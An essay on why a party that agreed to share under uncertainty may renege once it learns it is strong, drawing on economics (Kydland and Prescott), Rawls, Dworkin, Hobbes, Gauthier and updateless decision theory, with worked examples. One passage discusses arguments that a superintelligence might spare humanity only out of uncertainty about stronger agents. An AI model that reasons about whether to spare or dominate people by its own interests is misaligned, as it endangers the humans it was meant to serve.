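# Reneging on agreements made under uncertainty once one party learns it is strong

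## Why would a party that agreed to share want to stop once it is strong?

Two parties who expect to differ in wealth or power, but cannot yet tell which of them will have more, can both gain from agreeing that the luckier one will share with the other, or at least leave the other unharmed. Once they learn who is luckier, that party is better off keeping everything. This problem comes up in economics, in the study of insurance among people who have no court to turn to, in philosophical work on the social contract, and more recently in writing on advanced AI. The stakes can be income, land, political power or physical safety.

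The parties first agree to share, then learn their roles, and then perform the agreement. *Ex ante* means before they learn their roles, and *ex post* means after. The strong party is the one whose role is favourable and who now has to give, while the weak party is the one due to receive. A party reneges if it refuses to perform its part after learning that it would now give up more than it gains by performing. If nobody shares, each party keeps what it has, and economists call this no-agreement outcome autarky.

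Suppose two farmers promise each other in spring that whichever has the better harvest will feed the other through the winter. The promise benefits both at that point, since either crop may fail. By winter, the farmer with the better harvest no longer needs protection against a bad one, so keeping the promise would only mean giving away food.

The term "veil of ignorance", for choosing rules without knowing which position one will occupy, comes from the philosopher John Rawls. In his theory of justice, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* describes it, imaginary parties choose the basic principles of their society without knowing their class, wealth, race, sex, talents or even their own values. The economist John Harsanyi used a thinner veil, behind which the chooser knows everything about everyone except which person they are. *Harsanyi's simple "proof" of utilitarianism*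 quotes him as giving this chooser an "equal probability of being put in the place of any individual". Both veils are hypothetical devices for working out what is fair. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a hypothetical agreement of this kind creates no new duties, so there is nothing to renege on.

The economist James Buchanan started from uncertainty that people really have. A constitutional rule will govern countless future occasions on which a person may be in almost any role, and according to Liberty Fund's *Liberty Matters* (2013), this uncertainty has much the same effect as a formal veil of ignorance. His standard example, according to an essay at Econlib, is liability for accidents. People know a great deal about themselves, but not whether they will one day cause an accident or suffer one, so Buchanan thought they could agree almost unanimously on the rules. Once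 an accident happens, that uncertainty ends, and one of the two people involved would now prefer a different rule.

### An example with numbers

*Optimal Dynamic Risk Sharing when Enforcement is a Decision Variable* (Koeppl, 2005) studies two parties with random incomes and a fixed total between them, each free to leave the arrangement after seeing what the other has. In a single round of such a model, suppose there are 2 units of goods. One party will receive 1.5 and the other 0.5, and each is equally likely to receive the larger share. Each values an amount of goods *c* at ln *c*, the natural logarithm, which rises more slowly as *c* grows, so half a unit matters more to a poor party than to a rich one. They agree that the strong party will hand over 0.5, leaving each with 1.

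Before either party knows whether it is strong, sharing gives each a certain utility of ln 1 = 0, while not sharing gives an expected utility of ½ ln 1.5 + ½ ln 0.5 = ½(0.405) + ½(−0.693) = −0.144. A party would be equally happy with that gamble or a sure 0.866 units of goods. The agreement guarantees a full unit, so it is worth 0.134 units to each party, about 13 per cent of average income. Once a party learns it is strong, it can get ln 1.5 = 0.405 by not sharing, so sharing lowers its utility by 0.405.

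| | Either party, ex ante | Strong party, ex post | Weak party, ex post |
|---|---|---|---|
| The strong party pays | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Nobody shares | −0.144 | 0.405 | −0.693 |

Agreeing to share produces an ex ante gain because the weak party loses more without sharing (0.693) than the strong party gains (0.405). The ex ante gain is half the difference, or 0.144. An agreement to spare the weak has the same form wherever an attack would harm the victim more than it benefits the attacker. If both parties valued goods in proportion to their amount, the gain and the loss would cancel, and neither would expect to gain from the agreement.

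Promising a smaller transfer does not remove the temptation to renege, because in a single round any transfer leaves the party that makes it worse off. Suppose the strong party owes only a tenth of a unit. Before the parties know which of them will be strong, this agreement is still better than no sharing, with an expected utility of −0.087 against −0.144. Once the strong party knows it is strong, its utility is ln 1.4 = 0.336 if it makes the transfer and ln 1.5 = 0.405 if it does not.

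### What has changed, and what has not

A party can want to stop sharing once it is strong without having become greedier, because its probability of being strong has changed. Let *p* be the probability that a party gives to being the strong one. Not sharing is then worth *p* ln 1.5 + (1 − *p*) ln 0.5, and the equal split is worth 0. Not sharing is worth −0.144 when *p* = ½ and 0.405 when *p* = 1, although the party values goods by the same logarithm in both cases. The sign changes at about *p* = 0.63, so a party that thought itself more than 63 per cent likely to be strong would refuse the equal split even before the roles were certain. Above 75 per cent it would refuse even the smallest transfer. The parties can therefore miss their chance to agree if they wait until one of them has a good idea of how things will turn out.

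A party that reneges once it learns it is strong correctly judges that stopping serves its goals, and those goals are the same as when it agreed to share. It is unlike someone who has resolved to stop drinking and pours a glass anyway, against his own judgement at that moment of what is best for him. It is also unlike someone who pledged money at twenty to a cause he no longer believes in at fifty.

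A party that plans from the start to collect when weak and refuse when strong, against a partner who performs, can expect ½ ln 1.5 + ½ ln 1 = 0.203, which is better than the 0 from honest sharing. But the problem arises even when both parties sincerely mean to pay. Both would sign at once if someone offered to hold them to the agreement, since 0 is better than the −0.144 they expect without sharing. Without such an offer, whichever party turns out strong still has to choose between 0 from paying and 0.405 from refusing. If each can work this out in advance, neither will count on the other's promise, and each is left with −0.144. The freedom to renege therefore leaves even the party that later wants to use it worse off ex ante.

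### The same difficulty in government policy

A plan is time-inconsistent if it is the best plan when the planner makes it but no longer the best for that same planner when the time comes to carry it out. In the standard treatment, *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977), the economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott showed that a government's plans can be time-inconsistent even if society agrees on a fixed objective and officials know exactly what their actions will do.

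One example is a flood plain. Society is best off if nobody builds houses there, but once houses exist, it is best off protecting them with dams and levees. A government may announce that it will not provide this protection, but people can see that it will want to once the houses exist, so they build, and the army engineers then build the dams and levees. A law against building houses on the plain would have prevented this. Patents create a similar problem. The prospect of a patent encourages invention, but once the invention exists, it is efficient to let everybody copy it.

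Kydland and Prescott formalize this with two periods. The government chooses policies π₁ and π₂, and the public makes decisions *x*₁ and *x*₂. Because people look ahead, *x*₁ depends partly on what they expect π₂ to be. By the second period, *x*₁ has already been decided, so the government picks whatever π₂ is best given *x*₁. The plan that was best at the outset also took into account the effect of π₂ on *x*₁, multiplied by the value to society of a change in *x*₁. The two choices of π₂ coincide only if that product is zero, either because people's early decisions do not respond to later policy or because the response does not matter. The government can want to change its plan even though it weighs the whole future at every date and its preferences stay the same. Kydland and Prescott contrast their case with earlier work by Robert Pollak, in which successive generations want different things.

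In their model of inflation, unemployment falls only when inflation is higher than people expected, so a government that takes expectations as given is tempted to let prices rise. People foresee this and expect the higher rate. As a result, inflation is too high and unemployment is no lower than it would have been under stable prices. As with the two parties who end at −0.144, the harm comes from a temptation that everyone foresees.

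The resemblance has limits. In the policy case, other people make irrevocable decisions between the two dates, and Kydland and Prescott remark that uncertainty is not their central issue. In the sharing agreement, the strong party wants to stop only because it has learned that it is strong, and the weak party need not have done anything in the meantime.

The role of good will also differs. Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, stressed that the 1977 result is surprising because it holds even for a perfectly benevolent government and a population of identical households. It requires only that people's present choices depend on the policy they anticipate, and that those choices affect others. The government builds the levees because it is benevolent, whereas a benevolent strong party would hand over the half unit and the problem would not arise.

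### What the problem requires

So the first requirement is that the parties be self-interested. If the strong party gave equal weight to both positions, not sharing would be worth ½(0.405) + ½(−0.693) = −0.144 to it, the same as before it learned its role, and it would share even without having promised to. Partial concern for the other party can be enough. If the strong party counts the other's utility at a fraction *w* of its own, it prefers giving up the half unit to giving nothing when 0.693*w* exceeds 0.405, which means a *w* above about 0.585.

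A party can be self-regarding without being selfish. Rawls's parties are "mutually disinterested", but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that they may care a great deal about other people and causes. They just do not bargain for the other parties' benefit. A church or a nation that wants resources for its own purposes can be as strongly tempted to renege as a miser. The temptation depends on whether a party's concern stops at its own side, and in particular on whether it wants goods for "me", whoever that turns out to be. Decision theorists call this an indexical value.

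The problem also arises only when nobody enforces the agreement. In the example, a court that fined defaulters more than half a unit would solve it, because the strong party would then keep less by refusing than by paying. Koeppl points out that such institutions cannot make anyone perform. They work by threatening punishment, and they cost something to maintain. In his model the parties can buy punishing power each period, and the first small amounts cost next to nothing. They buy some whenever full risk sharing would fail without it, but they never rely on it alone. According to Koeppl, a promise holds up without enforcement only if what a party gets by paying now, plus what it expects from the arrangement later, is at least as good as keeping its income now and living on its own income afterwards. With only one round, there are no later gains, and the condition reduces to ln 1 ≥ ln 1.5,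 which is false.

Finally, the agreement has to be carried out after the parties learn their roles. Ordinary insurance avoids half of this problem because customers pay their premiums before anyone knows whose house will burn, so those whose houses don't burn have nothing left to withhold. The insurer still has to pay after the fire, which is one reason governments supervise insurers. The two parties in the example can't share in advance, because the half unit that has to change hands is part of an income that nobody has received yet. Rawls took the later stage, when roles are known, into account when he set up the earlier one. His parties choose only principles that they can all commit themselves to comply with.

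An AI system might one day meet all these conditions, and some writers hope that its earlier ignorance would lead it to spare people. *why asi might preserve its progenitors* argues that a superintelligence (an AI better than people at everything) could spare humanity even if it did not share human values, so long as it was unsure whether it would some day meet stronger agents who might judge it by how it had treated its makers. *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* traces related proposals to a 2007 message-board post by Rolf Nelson, and reports that Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher, denies that decision theory will save anyone. This restraint would be a policy rather than an agreement, but it depends on ignorance, as the farmers' promise does. *why asi might preserve its progenitors* concedes that the case for sparing people weakens considerably if the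 AI can inspect the minds of the others it meets and find that they do not care either. States and companies racing to build such systems face a version of the problem among themselves. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives a toy calculation in which two economies follow the same accelerating path, one slightly ahead of the other. The leader is about 20 times larger at one date and about 150 times larger one unit of time later, a far wider gap than the 1.5 to 0.5 split in the example.

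## Does the strong party have a reason to keep its word?

Someone who objects when a strong party keeps everything may mean that it is acting wrongly, or that it has misjudged its own interests. The moral objection depends a lot on whether the party promised anything. A farmer who shook hands on a deal in spring has given his word, unlike someone who merely would have agreed to such a deal if asked before knowing his luck.

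### Agreements that nobody made

In *The Original Position* (1973), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued that a hypothetical contract is "no contract at all". Suppose, he wrote, that on Monday he did not know the value of a painting he owned and would have accepted $100 for it. On Tuesday he discovers that it is valuable. It would be unfair for a court to make him sell it for $100 on Wednesday because he would have agreed on Monday, even though it was luck that nobody asked him then.

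Dworkin was attacking one argument from Rawls's original position, the imaginary meeting behind the veil of ignorance. Its first premise is that people ignorant of their own place in society would have consented to certain principles. Its second is that others may fairly hold a person to whatever he would have consented to in ignorance, even when he later knows more and does not consent. The painting is a counterexample to the second premise.

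The strong party resembles the owner of the painting, and also a gambler in another of Dworkin's examples, who holds a ticket on a longshot. Before the race, he might do well to sell the ticket for twice what he paid, but that doesn't entitle anyone to take it from him at that price when the horse is about to win. Dworkin distinguishes a person's antecedent interest, judged by what he knows when he chooses, from his actual interest, judged by how things turn out. In the example with 1.5 and 0.5 units of goods, sharing is in both parties' antecedent interest but against the strong party's actual interest. If the strong party never agreed to share, the fact that sharing was in its antecedent interest gives nobody a right to collect.

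Dworkin allowed that imagined consent sometimes matters. A doctor who finds a man unconscious and bleeding may ask whether he would agree to a transfusion, because the answer shows what the man would want at that moment. The strong party, by contrast, does not want to pay when asked. In another example, two poker players find mid-hand that the deck is one card short, and one refuses to throw the hand in because he knows he is going to win. His opponent can tell him that he would have accepted a rule requiring this before the game, but in saying so the opponent is only pointing out that the rule is fair and that the player's cards are his one reason for objecting. If the rule were unfair, his imagined agreement would not justify it.

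### Promises that people did make

Dworkin took a different view of actual contracts. If someone signs one because he has miscalculated his own interest, his signing is still a strong reason to think it fair to hold him to it. So if the owner really had sold his painting on Monday, he would owe it to the buyer on Wednesday.

The farmer with the good harvest has less to complain of than the owner of the painting, because he made no mistake. Both farmers knew in spring that one of them might do better and would then have to give up grain, and they made the promise for that case. An insurer can't refuse to pay for a fire on the grounds that it would never have sold the policy had it known the house would burn. The farmer who says "I would not agree to this now" is making the same excuse. The other farmer also gave something for the promise. He took on the risk of having to give up grain himself,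 and he may have planted differently or turned down another partner because he thought he was covered.

This reason gets much of its moral force from the uncertainty on both sides, so it applies only if both parties were in fact uncertain when they signed. If one farmer knew in spring that his field carried blight and hid it, the other can fairly say that they never shared the uncertainty that made the bargain worth signing.

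### Two replies to Dworkin

Defenders of Rawls answer that his argument never needed anyone's consent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, if the conditions of the original position correctly express our convictions about justice, we are committed to the principles that follow from them whether or not we agreed to them, and if we reject those principles, we fail to live up to our own convictions.

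The reply deals with the painting, but it changes the charge against the strong party from breaking a promise to acting unjustly. It also makes the veil of ignorance less important, a point Dworkin pressed with a dilemma. If principles that favour talented people are obviously unfair, nobody needs to imagine being ignorant of his talents to reject them. If they are not obviously unfair, ignorance changes what is in a person's interest as well as filtering out unfair bargains, and a talented person may ask why he should choose as though he did not know his talents. Dworkin still found the original position persuasive, and he looked for the deeper assumptions that explain why.

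Rawls's original position is a poor place to look for an answer to reneging because he stipulates that the parties can rely on one another not to renege. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Further Topics on the Original Position* explains, they assume "strict compliance", meaning that they choose principles on the understanding that everyone will follow them.

The other reply to Dworkin appeals to fair play, a principle that the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart stated in 1955 and Rawls took up. When people restrict their own freedom under the rules of a joint enterprise, those who benefit from their restraint owe the same restraint in return, even if they never promised it. The philosopher Robert Nozick objected in 1974 with the example of neighbours who take turns running a public-address system to entertain the neighbourhood. He denied that a resident who has enjoyed the broadcasts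 for months without asking for them must give up a day to run the system when his turn comes. Defenders of fair play usually answer that the duty falls on people who accept a benefit, and that the resident merely received one.

The strong farmer has accepted no grain from his neighbour. But if the scheme existed and he joined it, he was covered from spring to harvest, and this cover was worth something even though he never drew on it. For the same reason, a family whose house does not burn can't ask for its insurance premium back. If the scheme was only imaginary, nobody would have fed him had his own crop failed, so he has had no benefit to repay. Fair play therefore strengthens the case against a party that leaves a working scheme, including one it never formally joined, such as a welfare state, but not against a party that rejects a scheme that existed only in a thought experiment.

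People who have been strong since birth are the hardest case, since they were never at risk. Dworkin later used imagined insurance to address a version of this problem. *Freedom, Markets, and Well-Being* (2023), a set of Pomona College course notes, explains that nobody can buy insurance against something that has already happened, such as being born with a disability. Dworkin therefore asked what cover people would have bought had they not known whether they had a disability. This need not contradict his earlier essay, so long as the imagined policy only helps set the size of a transfer that people already owe for the sake of equality.

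These are all reasons for a party that cares about fairness or keeping its word. The strong party in the example cares only about goods for itself, so an argument has to show that keeping the agreement serves its interests to persuade it.

### The Foole and the hitchhiker

Thomas Hobbes considered the challenge in *Leviathan* (1651), where he attributed it to "the Foole". The Foole argues that each person is responsible for his own preservation and contentment, and that it is reasonable to do whatever serves them. Since breaking a covenant sometimes serves them, he concludes that it is sometimes reasonable to break one.

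In his answer, Hobbes considered a case where the other side has already kept its side of the agreement. He argued that we should judge an action by what its author could foresee, so a gamble does not become reasonable just because it pays off. He added that without a government nobody can survive alone, so everyone needs allies. People who know that a man breaks covenants will not accept him as an ally, and he can't sensibly count on their not finding out.

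This is good advice for most people, but it depends on the danger of being caught and the need for allies. The Foole can reply that he meant the cases where neither applies. Hobbes thought such cases rare because he took people to be roughly equal in power, so that even the weakest could kill the strongest by stealth or by joining with others. If a party is so strong that this is false, Hobbes's answer gives it no reason to keep its word. Its temptation to renege grows with the strength that the agreement was meant to offset.

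David Hume described how the temptation to break a bargain can stop people from cooperating in the first place. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes his example of two farmers whose corn ripens a day apart and who each need the other's help with the harvest. The farmer who would help first expects no help in return the next day, so he does not help, and both lose their crops. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other does, yet both prefer joint cooperation to joint refusal. Hume's farmers move in turn, but the difficulty remains because the one who goes first can work out what the other will do after getting his own corn in.

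In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit describes a man whose car breaks down at night in a desert. The only driver who comes by will rescue him for a reward, which the man can pay only after they reach his home. The man is a bad liar, and the driver can tell whether he will really pay. If he is someone who, once home, does whatever is then best for him, he will keep his money, so the driver leaves him in the desert. It is better for him to be someone who will pay, because the driver will then take him home, even though paying brings him nothing once he is there.

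*Leviathan*'s answer to the Foole relied on later allies, but in the desert example there need be no later dealings. *Morality as Parfitian-filtered Decision Theory?* treats the desert as a filter that lets through only minds that can perform an action when it can no longer cause them any benefit. It suggests that human evolution contained such filters, and that such actions feel to us like things we should do. If that is right, it explains why many people would pay the driver without a second thought, but it does not give someone who lacks the feeling a reason to pay.

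Parfit thought it could be rational to make oneself act irrationally, but he did not conclude that paying is rational for someone who cares only about himself. In another of his cases, a robber threatens to kill a man's children unless the man opens his safe. The man swallows a drug that makes him temporarily irrational, so that threats no longer work on him. Taking the drug is sensible, even though what he does under its influence is irrational.

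### Gauthier's constrained maximisation

David Gauthier tried to close that gap in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). He worked in the contractarian tradition, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces to Hobbes and describes as holding that self-interested people who reason well about their interests will act morally. His theory has no veil, so its agents know who they are and what they have. He calls an agent that always picks the action with the highest expected utility for itself a straightforward maximiser. A constrained maximiser does its part in a fair and mutually beneficial scheme with those who will reciprocate, provided it expects to do better that way than if everyone acted separately. With anyone else it acts as a straightforward maximiser.

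His argument runs as follows.

1. Many bargains are worth making only if each side will perform even when it could gain by not performing.
2. People can partly tell who will perform, and they make such bargains only with those who will.
3. So an agent can expect more utility if it has the disposition to perform towards others like itself than if it lacks it.
4. If it is rational to acquire a disposition, it is rational to act on it.
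5. So it is rational to perform, even when reneging would bring more.

According to Darwall (2022), Gauthier objects that the usual theory of rational choice is, in a certain way, self-defeating, because people who follow it are likely to do worse by its own standard than people who accept a theory that requires them to keep mutually beneficial agreements.

The philosopher Edward McClennen notes a detail in *Constrained Maximization and Resolute Choice* (1988) that shows the constraint is real. If two players face the same dilemma many times, both kinds of agent may return cooperation for cooperation. In the last round, only the constrained maximiser still cooperates, and only if it believes the other player is one too. McClennen explains that such an agent benefits from the opportunities its disposition brings, not from the choices it then makes.

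Gauthier's argument depends heavily on the second premise. He claims that people are "translucent" rather than transparent, so others can often but not always tell what they are disposed to do. Capraro and Halpern (2016) use a related idea to explain why people cooperate in experiments where they would earn more by refusing. A player may believe that if he switches to defecting, the other will notice, perhaps by sensing his guilt, and change what he does. This gives the player a self-interested reason to cooperate, but only while the other can still respond. In the sharing agreement, the weak party can no longer respond when the strong party decides whether to pay.

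### From the disposition to the act

In *Two Gauthiers?*, MacIntosh separates the claim that it is rational to acquire the disposition from the claim that it is then rational to act on it. Critics have mostly attacked Gauthier's fourth premise, which links the two claims, and a story by Gregory Kavka has become the standard test of it. Somers (2010) quotes the 1983 original in *Kavka’s toxin puzzle*. A billionaire offers you a toxin that would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. He will pay you a million dollars tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink it tomorrow afternoon. You need not drink it, and if you form the intention, the money will be in your account hours before the time to drink.

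By the afternoon you either have the money or you don't, and drinking the toxin brings only a day of pain. The intention to drink was clearly worth having, but it is hard to see why that makes the toxin worth drinking. Levy's *On the Rationalist Solution to Gregory Kavka's Toxin Puzzle* examines the attempt to show that drinking is rational because intending to drink was. Levy rejects both the argument that intending to drink amounts to a promise to oneself and Gauthier's argument from self-interest.

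The strong party's position is much the same. It got all the benefit of being trustworthy at the outset, when it gained a partner who would have kept its word had the roles been reversed. Now it can only lose by keeping its own word. If the fourth premise fails, Gauthier has shown only that it would be good to be the sort of party that keeps its word, and a party that isn't that sort, or can stop being that sort, has no reason to keep it.

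The problem also affects the disposition itself. An agent that knows it will see no reason to drink the toxin tomorrow can't easily intend tonight to drink it. Similarly, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy questions why either of two transparent players should expect the other to carry out an intention when ignoring it is more advantageous. A good judge of character would see that the other player will reconsider, as well as seeing its good intention. *A Multi-Stage Game Model of Morals by Agreement* (2010) (the multi-stage model) adds that Gauthier never specified how agents acquire the disposition to constrain themselves.

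One reply is that the critics assume what they need to prove. They judge each act by what it will cause from then on, and Gauthier argues that agents who judge this way do worse. The driver, who won't rescue a hitchhiker who reasons like this, might find it odd to call that reasoning rational. But believing a theory can make someone worse off even if the theory is true. The man who took the drug did better than he would have with a clear head, yet nobody concludes that the drug improved his reasoning.

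Another reply is to consider which agents it would be best to build, rather than whether each act is rational. The philosopher Peter Danielson did this with computer programs that can read one another's code before they play a prisoner's dilemma. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one of his programs approximated constrained maximisation. It cooperated with copies of itself and with unconditional cooperators, and defected against unconditional defectors. Another did even better because it also exploited the unconditional cooperators. Such a program just runs its code, so it never has to decide again whether to follow through, as the person in Kavka's toxin puzzle does in the afternoon. The approach suits a party that can't change its own rule once it learns that it is strong, but it gives a party that can change its rule no argument for keeping its word.

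### Resolute choice

McClennen's solution is to deny that the agent acts against its preferences when it keeps the agreement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) describes the general problem, in which a series of choices serves a person's concerns badly although each choice seems well suited to them. A sophisticated chooser predicts its own later choices and plans around them. It foresees that it would renege, so it never makes the sharing agreement. A resolute chooser adopts the plan that is best at the outset and carries it out because it has adopted that plan.

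McClennen's argument has three premises. An agent that can carry out such plans does better by its own standards than one that can't. An agent's preferences about what to do may reasonably depend on the plan it is carrying out as well as on the outcomes still ahead. And if such context-dependent preferences are useful, they are rational to have. McClennen concludes that a resolute agent does not choose against its preferences. He therefore thinks it somewhat misleading to call it a constrained maximiser, because it maximises its preferences over the available actions, though not over the outcomes considered separately.

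The main objection to McClennen's argument is that a party does not acquire a preference for finishing plans merely because having it would be useful. The preference would help the strong party at the outset, but a party that wants only goods will still want only goods once it learns it is strong. A party that already has the preference will keep the agreement without needing an argument, so McClennen has only shown the other kind of party that it would have been better off with different preferences.

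The sharing agreement is also harder for all these theories than the hitchhiker's bargain. The hitchhiker who pays is still better off than if he had never made the promise, since he would otherwise be in the desert. A weaker principle than Gauthier's would cover him, one that tells agents to carry out a plan as long as it leaves them better off than if they had never adopted it. The strong party fails that test, because it ends with a utility of 0 if it keeps the agreement and would have had 0.405 if it had never agreed. Its reason to keep the agreement must come from what it would have gained if it had turned out weak, which is the kind of reason that updateless theories of choice accept.

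### The example again

Before the parties know their roles, the 1.5/0.5 example is a prisoner's dilemma. Each party either pays or refuses when strong, and its expected utility depends on whether its partner would pay or refuse.

| | Partner pays when strong | Partner refuses when strong |
|---|---|---|
| Party pays when strong | 0 | −0.347 |
| Party refuses when strong | 0.203 | −0.144 |

A party that pays when it is strong and gets nothing when it is weak does worst, with ½ ln 1 + ½ ln 0.5 = −0.347. If nobody can tell who is reliable, refusing to pay when strong is better by 0.203, whether or not the partner is reliable. If everyone can tell perfectly, reliable parties sign only with each other and get 0, while unreliable ones find no reliable partner and get −0.144. Gauthier's argument works in the second case.

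For the cases in between, let *t* be the proportion of reliable parties, *a* the chance that two reliable parties recognise each other and sign, and *e* the chance that an unreliable party fools a reliable one into signing. Compared with having no agreement, a reliable party gains 0.144 when it signs with another reliable one and loses 0.203 when someone fools it. An unreliable party gains 0.347 whenever it fools someone. Being reliable pays if

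*t* × *a* × 0.144 − (1 − *t*) × *e* × 0.203 > *t* × *e* × 0.347,

which simplifies to *a*/*e* > 1 + 1.41/*t*. If nearly everyone else is reliable, recognition must be about 2.4 times as likely as deception. If half are, the ratio must exceed 3.8, and if one in ten is, about 15.

Wapner (2024), who studies the toxin puzzle with an imperfect lie detector, puts the estimated accuracy of current detectors at 70 to 80 per cent, both for recognising true statements and for catching false ones. Suppose that each party reads the other this well and that the two readings are independent. At 80 per cent accuracy, *a* is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 and *e* is 0.2, a ratio of 3.2. A party then does better by being reliable only if more than about 64 per cent of parties are already reliable. At 75 per cent accuracy the ratio is 2.25, and a party never does better by being reliable.

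Even this is generous to Gauthier, because a lie detector tests sincerity. A party may sincerely intend to share, pass the test, and still stop sharing when it learns that it is strong. Its partners have to predict what it will do later, in a position it has not yet been in.

Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, argues that Gauthier's reasoning fails as an account of strategic choice and may apply only to a single actor joining a population of rule-followers who are not themselves choosing rationally. In the example, a newcomer can take *t* as given, but if everyone is choosing, *t* depends on what they choose. With 80 per cent accuracy, if less than 64 per cent of the population is reliable at the start, each member has a reason to be unreliable, and the reliable proportion falls further.

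Gauthier's argument also requires the party to want partners, and a party wants them less as it grows more confident of being strong. A party with even odds of being strong needs the ratio of recognition to deception to exceed 2.4, even when nearly everyone is reliable. A party that thinks itself 60 per cent likely to be strong needs a ratio above 8, because it expects to give more often and receive less often. Above 63 per cent, a party would refuse even a guaranteed equal split, so no ratio is high enough.

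Even a constrained maximiser would decline the agreement if it already knew it was strong when someone proposed it. A strong party's only self-interested reason to honour an agreement it has already made is that others are watching and it may need them in a future bargain where it could be the weak one. If it expects to stay strong, it has no such reason to care what they think of its character. Gauthier accepted a related consequence of his theory, that people with nothing to offer in cooperation fall outside the morality he derives, and the weak party is in that position as soon as the strong one no longer needs it.

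## What if an agent decides as though it had not learned that it is strong?

The strong party reneges because it acts on the news that it is strong. Some decision theorists have described an "updateless" agent that would not. An ordinary agent revises its probabilities when it learns something and then picks the act with the highest expected value. An updateless agent instead picks a policy, a plan that assigns an act to every observation it might make. It picks the policy with the highest expected value under the beliefs it held before observing anything, then performs the act that policy assigns to what it has observed.

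This does not make the agent ignorant. It may know perfectly well that it is strong, and its policy may assign one act to strength and another to weakness. A farmer who decides in spring to carry an umbrella on wet days and leave it at home on dry ones has a policy of this kind, and he ends up doing the same as a neighbour who looks out of the window each morning and then decides. To see why, take some observation *o*. Before the agent makes it, a policy is worth

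P(*o*) × (its value if *o* happens) + (1 − P(*o*)) × (its value if *o* does not happen).

An ordinary agent that has seen *o* cares only about the first of these two values. Usually the act that a policy assigns to *o* does not affect the second value, so the same act is best for both kinds of agent. They choose differently only when what an agent would do on seeing *o* affects what happens to it when it does not see *o*.

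Wei Dai, a computer engineer, proposed updateless decision theory in *Towards a New Decision Theory*. His agent is a program that receives an input and returns an output. For each possible output, it estimates what would happen in all the worlds it considers possible, and it returns the output with the highest expected utility. It skips the usual separate step of ruling out the worlds that its input contradicts.

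### A coin that has already landed

The standard test case is counterfactual mugging. In Scott Alexander's version, from the Slate Star Codex post *The Hour I First Believed* (2018), the mugger is God. God tosses a coin. If it lands heads, he asks you for $5. If it lands tails, he gives you $1,000,000, but only if he predicts that you would have paid the $5 on heads, and his predictions are always right. The coin has landed heads, and he asks for the money.

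| Policy | Heads | Tails | Expected value before the toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay on heads | −$5 | $1,000,000 | $499,997.50 |
| Refuse on heads | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Someone who has seen heads compares −$5 with $0 and refuses to pay, whereas an updateless agent compares the figures in the last column and pays. The updateless agent then ends up poorer than if nobody had made it the offer, like the strong party but unlike Parfit's hitchhiker.

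This works even if God's predictions are only slightly better than chance. If they are right with probability *a*, then on tails a payer gets the million with probability *a* and a refuser gets it with probability 1 − *a*. Paying is the better policy whenever (2*a* − 1) × 1,000,000 exceeds 5, so *a* only has to exceed 50.00025 per cent.

Alexander argues that anyone designing an AI would want it to pay, since it gets the million on tails only if it is willing to pay. For the same reason, you should make yourself willing to pay if you can do so before the toss. He then suggests that making a decision may be like deciding how one is programmed, in which case even a person whom God surprises after the toss should pay. This last step resembles Gauthier's argument that if a disposition is good to have, it is rational to act on it. The same reply applies to both: once the coin has landed, an agent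 that was not already updateless can see nothing to gain from becoming so.

An agent that follows updateless theory needs no promise or device to hold it to its plan, because when the time comes to pay, it still judges the whole policy by its earlier beliefs. An ordinary agent would want to become such an agent before the coin lands, but would no longer want to afterward.

### From the coin to the rich and the poor

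Alexander then replaces the coin with the chance of being born rich or poor. A poor person tells a rich one that God decided which of them would be rich. Before God decided, the poor person had resolved that if he were the rich one, he would give to the other if and only if he predicted that the other would have done the same for him. He asks whether the rich person will now give to him. Alexander thinks that people who would pay the mugger might well agree to give, and that this is most of the way to morality.

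He adds that they would have to ignore some complications, such as whether the poor person can really predict the rich one's thoughts, and whether the poor person really made his resolution before he knew he was poor. These complications are most of the problem for a party deciding whether to share. Someone who resolves to be generous after discovering that he has nothing gives up nothing, so his resolution is poor evidence of what he would have done with money. In the mugging, God keeps his word and knows everything, whereas the rich and the poor person have to rely on their own judgments of each other.

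In the example with 1.5 and 0.5 units of goods, suppose that one party is updateless and that nothing it does or would do affects how its partner behaves. Refusing when strong is then better by 0.203 whoever the partner is, just as it was when nobody could tell reliable parties from unreliable ones. The updateless party therefore still keeps everything when it is strong, even though it decides by its earlier beliefs, as the theory requires.

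An updateless party has reason to pay only if its paying is connected to what the other party would have done with the roles reversed. Let *g* be how much its being a payer raises the probability that the other party would have paid. Paying costs it 0.405 when it is strong, and being a payer gains it an expected *g* × 0.693 when it is weak. Since the roles are equally likely, it should pay when *g* is above 0.585.

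This is also the weight that a strong party had to give the weak party's utility before it would share out of concern alone. The updateless party shares instead because it might have been the one to receive. In the mugging, the value of *g* is only 0.000005, because the prize is 200,000 times the payment. With a prize that large, it is easy to overlook how strong the connection must be in an ordinary sharing agreement. A smaller transfer lowers the required strength, to 0.38 for a tenth of a unit, but never below a third.

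Updateless choice also does not require an agent to honor every agreement it would have made. Dworkin's owner would have sold his painting for $100 on Monday, before he learned that it was valuable. A policy of still selling it for $100 on Wednesday would have been worth having only if some buyer would have paid him $100 for the painting had it proved worthless, and would have done so because he had that policy. No such buyer existed, so even an updateless owner keeps his painting.

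### Prediction, similarity and inspection

Prediction could supply the connection. Suppose each party, when strong, pays if it predicts that the other would have paid, and these predictions are right with probability *a*. Then *g* is 2*a* − 1, and the party should pay if *a* exceeds about 0.79. The lie detectors in Wapner's estimate, at 70 to 80 per cent, barely reach this. However, the party that would have been strong has to make the prediction, and strength may bring better means of predicting people. A weak party that can't predict the strong one's behaviour now might have predicted it well if their roles had been reversed.

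But the strong party also has to believe that, if their positions had been reversed, the weak party would have used those means to decide whether to pay, rather than keeping everything. That situation never arose, and the weak party would make the claim whether or not it was true.

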